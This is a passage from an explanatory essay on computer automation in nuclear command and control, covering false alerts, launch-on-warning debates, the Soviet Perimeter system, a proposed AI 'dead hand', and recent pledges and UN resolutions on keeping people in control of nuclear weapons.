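| 1% | 52% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.02% | 99% | 1% | 40% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year. It is much weaker evidence on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.02 per cent a year, although the danger over the next 50 years is about 40 times greater at the higher rate. Someone who had considered only those two rates, and thought them equally likely, should now give the lower one a probability of about 66 per cent.

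The clean record is therefore consistent with both schools' views. Those who trust the safeguards point out that a very safe system would produce such a record. Sagan's supporters reply that a system with a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster would also have produced it about half the time.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors of a dangerous period always look back on a record without a fatal disaster. If a nuclear war would have left nobody to study the question, we may learn little about how likely it was from the fact that it didn't happen. This matters less for accidental launches that most of humanity would have survived. Their absence is ordinary evidence that the risk was not very high.

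Near misses are also evidence that the two sides interpret differently. Each false alert shows that the machines can fail and that people can catch the failure. None of the 999 Missile Display Conferences between 1977 and 1983 led to a launch. If these cases are independent and comparable, the chance that one leads to a launch is at most about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the six Threat Assessment Conferences, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39 per cent. None of the six took place during a crisis in which both superpowers had their nuclear forces on high alert.

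## Deciding which tasks a computer may be given

If a government can't show that a computer is reliable enough, it can still limit the harm from the computer's errors by choosing which tasks to give it. The critics of the 1980s proposed that a computer should decide alone only where people can bear an occasional mistake and correct it.

### Two conditions for refusing automatic decision

Thompson gave the rule its most definite form. He called it foolhardy to depend on automatic decisions when two conditions hold together:

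1. The situations are so varied, and depend so much on context, that nobody can realistically list them all in advance.
2. Nobody can correct the resulting mistakes through the ordinary cycle of using a system, seeing it fail and changing it.

A task should be kept from a computer only if the situations it involves cannot be fully specified in advance and a mistake cannot be undone. Geologists in the 1980s could use a computer to look for mineral deposits, which vary endlessly, because a wrong answer led only to a wasted drill hole. A failure of the strong link in a warhead cannot be undone, but its designers can specify exactly which signal should open it. Automatic launch on warning meets both conditions for refusal.

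Thompson observed that people used the complex expert systems of his day only as advisers and checked their output. He wanted to make this supervision compulsory, and concluded that nobody should deploy an automatic system where people have no time to supervise it. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had recently installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets. By his reasoning, if eight minutes is too short for supervision, automation is not an acceptable response to the shortage of time.

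He went too far when he applied the same rule to nuclear reactors and concluded that they could not have reliable automatic safety systems. Reactors shut themselves down automatically, and engineers accept this because an unnecessary shutdown does little harm. The rule should also take into account whether some available action is safe even when it is mistaken. A launch computer has no such action, because firing by mistake is a catastrophe and waiting during a real attack may have serious consequences.

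The idea of a correctable mistake also needs dividing. Programmers had already corrected Patriot's clock before the attack at Dhahran, but the correction arrived a day too late for the 28 soldiers who died. What matters for a tolerable error rate is how many errors people reverse before anyone is harmed. Suppose they catch a fraction r of them in time. With H as the harm a government accepts each year, n as the number of judgements a year and C as the harm from one uncaught error, the earlier limit of H/(nC) on the probability of error per judgement becomes:

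H / (nC(1 − r))

If people catch 99 per cent of a computer's errors in time, it may make 100 times as many errors as it could if they caught none. Being able to repair the program later does not make a higher error rate tolerable if people catch none of the errors in time.

### Earlier versions of the rule

The rule has no clear single inventor, though the mathematician Norbert Wiener came close to it in 1960. He warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. This anticipates Thompson's second condition, although Wiener was writing more about mistaken purposes than about error rates.

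Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He believed some decisions belonged to people even if a machine could make them accurately, so his objection would apply even to a system that made no errors in testing.

Virginia Schaefer gave an early account of which computer errors are tolerable in Science for the People in 1981. She wrote that people had come to accept errors in bills and bank statements as "worth a certain amount of risk", but she compared an error in the attack-warning system to the total failure of a heart pacemaker, multiplied by millions of lives. Thompson's article came later, since it mentions the medium-range missiles of the mid-1980s, and it turned her contrast into a test for other tasks.

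Smith also wanted to keep people involved because instructions are always incomplete, and armies expect soldiers to notice when an order no longer makes sense. A court martial can punish a soldier who kills civilians even if he was following orders. Smith did not rule out a responsible computer in the distant future, but he thought it too would sometimes do the wrong thing. He wanted treaties to slow the weapons down because he believed any system needs room for failure.

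### Seven tasks compared

Armed forces use computers for routine work as well as for warning. Borning mentions personnel records, inventories and payrolls. The table applies the rule to seven tasks, starting with the one where errors are easiest to tolerate.

| Task | Who would notice an error | How soon | Whether anyone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The person paid the wrong amount | On payday | Yes |
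| Maintenance records | Technicians at the next inspection | Days to months | Usually, if the part has not failed |
| Translation | A second translator or the other government | Minutes to days | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Sorting intelligence | Analysts, if they see what the computer discarded | Hours to years | Sometimes |
| Attack warning | Officers with direct data from the sensors | Minutes | Yes, until a launch |
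| Target planning | Reviewers, or nobody until a weapon lands | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis | Only before a launch |
| Launch | Everyone | Within about half an hour | No |

Payroll is clearly a task that a computer may be given, because most errors can be corrected afterwards. If a program makes a million payments a month and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, 1,000 people are paid incorrectly. If 99 per cent of them complain and get their money, ten errors remain uncorrected.

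Maintenance is riskier to automate than it looks, because the records sometimes concern warheads. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. People made this mistake, but a computer that tracked the missiles could make a similar one. A program might therefore schedule inspections by itself while a person physically checks any weapon before it moves.

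Translation is safe as long as someone can compare the result with the original. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was designed to allow this, with each government writing in its own language and the recipient's translators working from the original text. A computer could produce the first draft, but a leader who relied on that draft alone during a crisis would lose the protection of having it checked against the original.

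Errors in sorting intelligence are harder to see. Borning describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a single massive nuclear attack. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

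People made that mistake without a computer, but a program that searched for related reports would probably have grouped the same four together, and faster. Letting a computer sort reports is tolerable if analysts can return to each original and have time to question it. It is more dangerous when the computer's grouping counts as evidence of an attack, as intelligence did under NORAD's rules for a high-confidence warning.

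Whether a computer may be given the task of attack warning depends on what the alarm triggers. In 1975, according to Science for the People, an American warning satellite over Siberia was dazzled, and the military readily assumed that the Soviet Union had used a secret anti-satellite weapon. Observers waited long enough to learn that the cause was a large fire on a gas pipeline. A computer can raise such an alarm automatically, since speed matters and officers can still reject it. If the same program's alarm could start a launch, this kind of error would no longer be tolerable.

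Target planning is desk work, but it is more dangerous than it looks because planners cannot learn from the results of carrying out a nuclear plan. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had been trying to locate a Yugoslav military supply office and picked the wrong building. Checking several databases did not expose the mistake, because they still listed the embassy at its old address. A nuclear planner has months in peacetime to have someone check a site, but may have only minutes when changing targets during a war.

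Launch fails every part of the test. The other six tasks can all provide input to it, so restricting launch alone does not make them safe.

### The case against the rule

People make mistakes too, so an officer whose approval is required may block a justified launch. Suppose, as before, that real attacks come once in 1,000 years and convincing false alerts once a century. If the officer rejects 90 per cent of the false alerts and 10 per cent of the real ones, then over 1,000 years he prevents an average of nine mistaken launches and blocks an average of 0.1 justified ones. His veto does more good than harm unless failing to launch in a real attack is more than 90 times as bad as launching by mistake.

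A much better machine could reverse this result. If false alerts came once in 100,000 years, the same officer would prevent, on average, only 0.009 mistaken launches in 1,000 years and still block 0.1 justified ones. His veto would then be worthwhile only if a mistaken launch was more than 11 times as bad as a failure to respond. The case for human supervision would therefore weaken if someone could show that a machine's false alerts were that rare in a crisis, but nobody knows how to test this.

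A second objection is that delay can invite an attack. An enemy that knows a country will wait may hope to destroy its missiles or kill its leaders before it can respond, and a rule that gives people more time does not help if they are dead or cut off by then. Borning noted that attacks on leaders and command systems are among the most efficient in military terms, because destroying them takes far less effort than finding every weapon.

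The third objection is that a guaranteed response may deter an attack better than a human decision. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, considered an extreme version, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union attacked. It would be frightening, and no argument could stop it from retaliating. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. His conclusion follows from the formula above when r is zero and C is as large as possible.

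### The argument over launch on warning

Launch on warning was the main policy that the critics' rule would forbid. Versions of the policy differed in how much they left to the computer. In the version most often considered, according to Science for the People, the president could only choose yes or no, and the missiles were aimed at cities because the Soviet silos would supposedly be empty. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, objected in 1969 to a "preprogrammed President". William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research and was enthusiastic about military electronics, reportedly said he could not discuss the option without breaking into tears.

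Richard Garwin made a moral case for launch on warning. He argued that missiles meant for this purpose would not be aimed at Soviet silos, so they would be no use for a surprise attack on Soviet forces. He admitted that some chance of error would remain and judged it worth accepting.

Some opponents of launch on warning worried about more than computer error. A 1979 RAND report objected that the policy would let the Soviet Union decide when the United States used its land-based missiles. The Economist called launch on warning "madness" after a false alert, then argued for moving new MX missiles between shelters so that they could survive an attack. Paul Warnke, a former arms-control negotiator, thought the whole problem was exaggerated because about two-thirds of American nuclear forces would remain even if a Soviet strike destroyed every silo.

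Governments have preferred to stay vague about whether they would launch their missiles before an incoming attack lands. In May 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey told senators that MX missiles in existing silos would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". According to Borning, they then refused to say whether the United States was moving towards launching under attack. The Soviet Union hinted that it might adopt launch on warning if NATO deployed Pershing II missiles, which could arrive within 12 minutes. Its defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that it was adopting this policy.

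The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* stated more explicitly that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". Blair had testified in the 1980s that stated policy was a poor guide to what the forces were organised to do, which at the time was to launch on warning. The 2022 wording is consistent with the critics' rule only if the military also trains and equips its forces to wait.

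### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union's backup system, Perimeter, is often cited as proof that a state has already automated retaliation. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes a system that kept people in the last step:

1. In a crisis, the leadership could send a preliminary command that activated the system.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and ground shocks.
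3. If explosions had occurred and communication with the leadership had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker had authority to act.
4. They could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters and would send launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Perimeter entered service in 1985. It violates Thompson's rule less than launch on warning does, because it waits for explosions. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning.

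That benefit depends on the officers and sensors working as intended. The conditions for a launch are also less independent than they look, because a conventional war could both give leaders a reason to activate the system and destroy their communications. The main safeguards against a mistaken order would then be the sensors and a few officers who could consult nobody. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred American leaders who did not know about it. Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

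The United States had its own command rockets from the 1960s until 1991, but people had to record the order and launch the rockets. Borning raised the possibility of a more automatic system, in which forces on high alert would fire if they heard nothing from their commanders for a certain time. He noted that any such plans would be highly classified. Such a system would be dangerous because a broken radio link would have the same effect as a launch order.

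In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (August 2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic and cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They proposed an American AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces. It would do more than Perimeter because it would also judge whether an attack was happening.

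Critics replied quickly. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Matt Field recalled Petrov's false alert. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before using AI. The proposal also meets both of Thompson's conditions. Lowther and McGiffin were right that some new missiles shorten the warning time, but this justifies automation only if the United States must retaliate before the missiles land. Submarines at sea remove much of that need. Britain relies on them entirely, and its prime minister leaves each submarine commander a sealed letter with instructions in case the government is destroyed.

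### Buying time

If nobody has time to correct an error, a government can try to create more time. A simple model shows how much a delay might help. Suppose officers take six minutes on average to expose a false alert, roughly as long as they took in November 1979, and that their chance of doing so is the same in every minute. The probability that they expose it within t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/6).

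| Time before an irreversible decision | Share of false alerts exposed |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 28% |
| 7 minutes | 69% |
| 30 minutes | 99.3% |

On Blair's timeline, a president has two to seven minutes to decide after the radar data arrive. The model overstates the benefit of short delays if some errors are hard to detect, but after half an hour the officers would know the alert was false because no warheads would have landed. A rule against launching before an explosion therefore gives most of the protection available against false alerts from sensors and computers.

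Blair proposed that the United States aim for a longer wait, which he called "no immediate second use". Under this policy, nobody could order a nuclear response until 24 hours after a Soviet attack. The extra time would do little more to expose a false alert, but it would let leaders find out what had happened and choose a response. Submarine missiles could survive the wait, but Borning thought the harder question was whether the command system could survive long enough to send the order.

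There were reasons to doubt that military communications would work when needed. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 per cent of attempts to use the worldwide military command system succeeded. Borning also tells of General Paul Wagoner, then in charge of NORAD's combat operations, who picked up a special telephone to the Pentagon to show a journalist how it worked, but nothing happened. He explained that he had not known he had to dial 0 for the operator. A policy of waiting needs more money for mobile command posts and protected communications, and nobody can test them in a real nuclear war.

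Another way to gain time is de-alerting, which means changing weapons physically so that crews need hours or days to fire them. In 1997 Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed steps such as disabling the missiles' launch circuits with switches that maintenance crews would have to reset by hand, and storing warheads apart from missiles. Governments have done some of this. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older land-based missiles off alert, and the Soviet Union responded with reductions of its own. Britain announced in 1998 that its submarines would normally need several days' notice to fire.

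De-alerting can be dangerous in a crisis. If one country starts to reconnect its warheads, the other may see preparations for an attack and hurry to do the same. Whichever finishes first might be tempted to strike while it is ahead. Countries can reduce this danger by leaving enough weapons on submarines that neither gains much from finishing first. De-alerting therefore works best for the silo-based missiles that create the pressure to launch early. Inspectors would still have trouble checking a switch inside a silo, though less than they would have checking a submarine.

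These measures complement a restriction on computers, because a ban on automatic launch still leaves a president only a few minutes to decide. A delay gives people a chance to catch human and machine errors before they have consequences.

### Taking launch on warning to court

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer specialist in California, sued the secretary of defense in federal court in San Francisco, seeking a limit that Congress had not imposed. According to Borning, Johnson claimed that the secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. Johnson argued that this was illegal because it took away Congress's constitutional power to declare war and, since the president would not have time to decide, passed presidential powers to subordinates.

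Johnson's second argument applied whether or not the computers worked. If the president has too little time to make a real decision, presidential approval is a formality, and whoever designed the procedure has in effect decided. No court ordered the government to change its policy. American judges generally leave disputes about military strategy to Congress and the president, which is a serious obstacle to any such case.

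### What the pledges and laws require

Since 2022 several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Their words cover different parts of the process.

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only such joint statement by the United States and China. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI for warning, intelligence and the advice on which a leader would base that decision. The statement includes no means of verification.

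Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to attack warning, but its scope depends on which actions count as critical. Using a program to discard a satellite image might not count, although it could determine what the president is told.

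American law is narrower, because the policy in the defence law for fiscal year 2025 covers only "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, so it applies after the president has decided. In April 2023, members of both houses of Congress introduced a stronger bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

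The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico. Member states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that direct nuclear forces, including any that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to adopt policies ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Despite the word "demands", such resolutions do not bind governments. The text doesn't define control or oversight, and a system that automatically reported an attack and recommended a response could still comply if a person made the final choice.

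None of these texts sets a minimum time for the decision or requires evidence independent of the computer. An officer with 30 seconds and a single screen could satisfy most of them. The false alerts of 1979, 1980 and 1983 suggest that such an officer would be poorly placed to catch an error.

### How the nuclear states have responded

UN General Assembly records show that the resolution passed on 1 December 2025 with 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The opposition came mostly from countries with nuclear weapons. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists eight states that voted against it in committee the month before: six with nuclear weapons, plus Argentina and Burundi. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed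 the resolution or abstained.

The table sets those votes beside each state's best-known public commitment on who decides. Several of these commitments predate the debate over AI.

| State | Public commitment | Resolution of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human involvement in actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions (2022) | Against in committee |
| Britain | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" (2022) | Against in committee |
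| France | Same joint wording as Britain and the United States (2022) | Against in committee |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Not in favour |
| Russia | Published doctrine gives the decision to the president, but Perimeter remains | Against in committee |
| India | Only civilian political leaders may authorise retaliation (2003) | Not in favour |
| Pakistan | A National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister decides | Not in favour |
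| Israel | None, since it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against in committee |
| North Korea | A 2022 law provides for automatic retaliation | Against in committee |

North Korea's law departs most clearly from the critics' rule. It provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided beforehand. It is unclear from the text whether a machine or an officer would carry this out. The law may be meant mainly to deter attempts to kill Kim Jong Un, but it makes a mistaken report of such an attempt extremely dangerous.

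The votes of Britain, France and the United States are harder to interpret, since all three had already promised human control. The resolution went further than their promise by covering whole systems and inviting states to report on how they carry out their policies. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection that a companion resolution, on military AI in general, risked "creating a global governance regime". The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before. According to the United Nations, the companion resolution passed by 167 votes to five, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voting against.

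A vote against the resolution shows that the states with the weapons are unwilling to let others set the terms, but it therefore doesn't prove that a government plans to automate a launch. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026.

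States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control over them. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for such control at the end of a conference in New York, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend.
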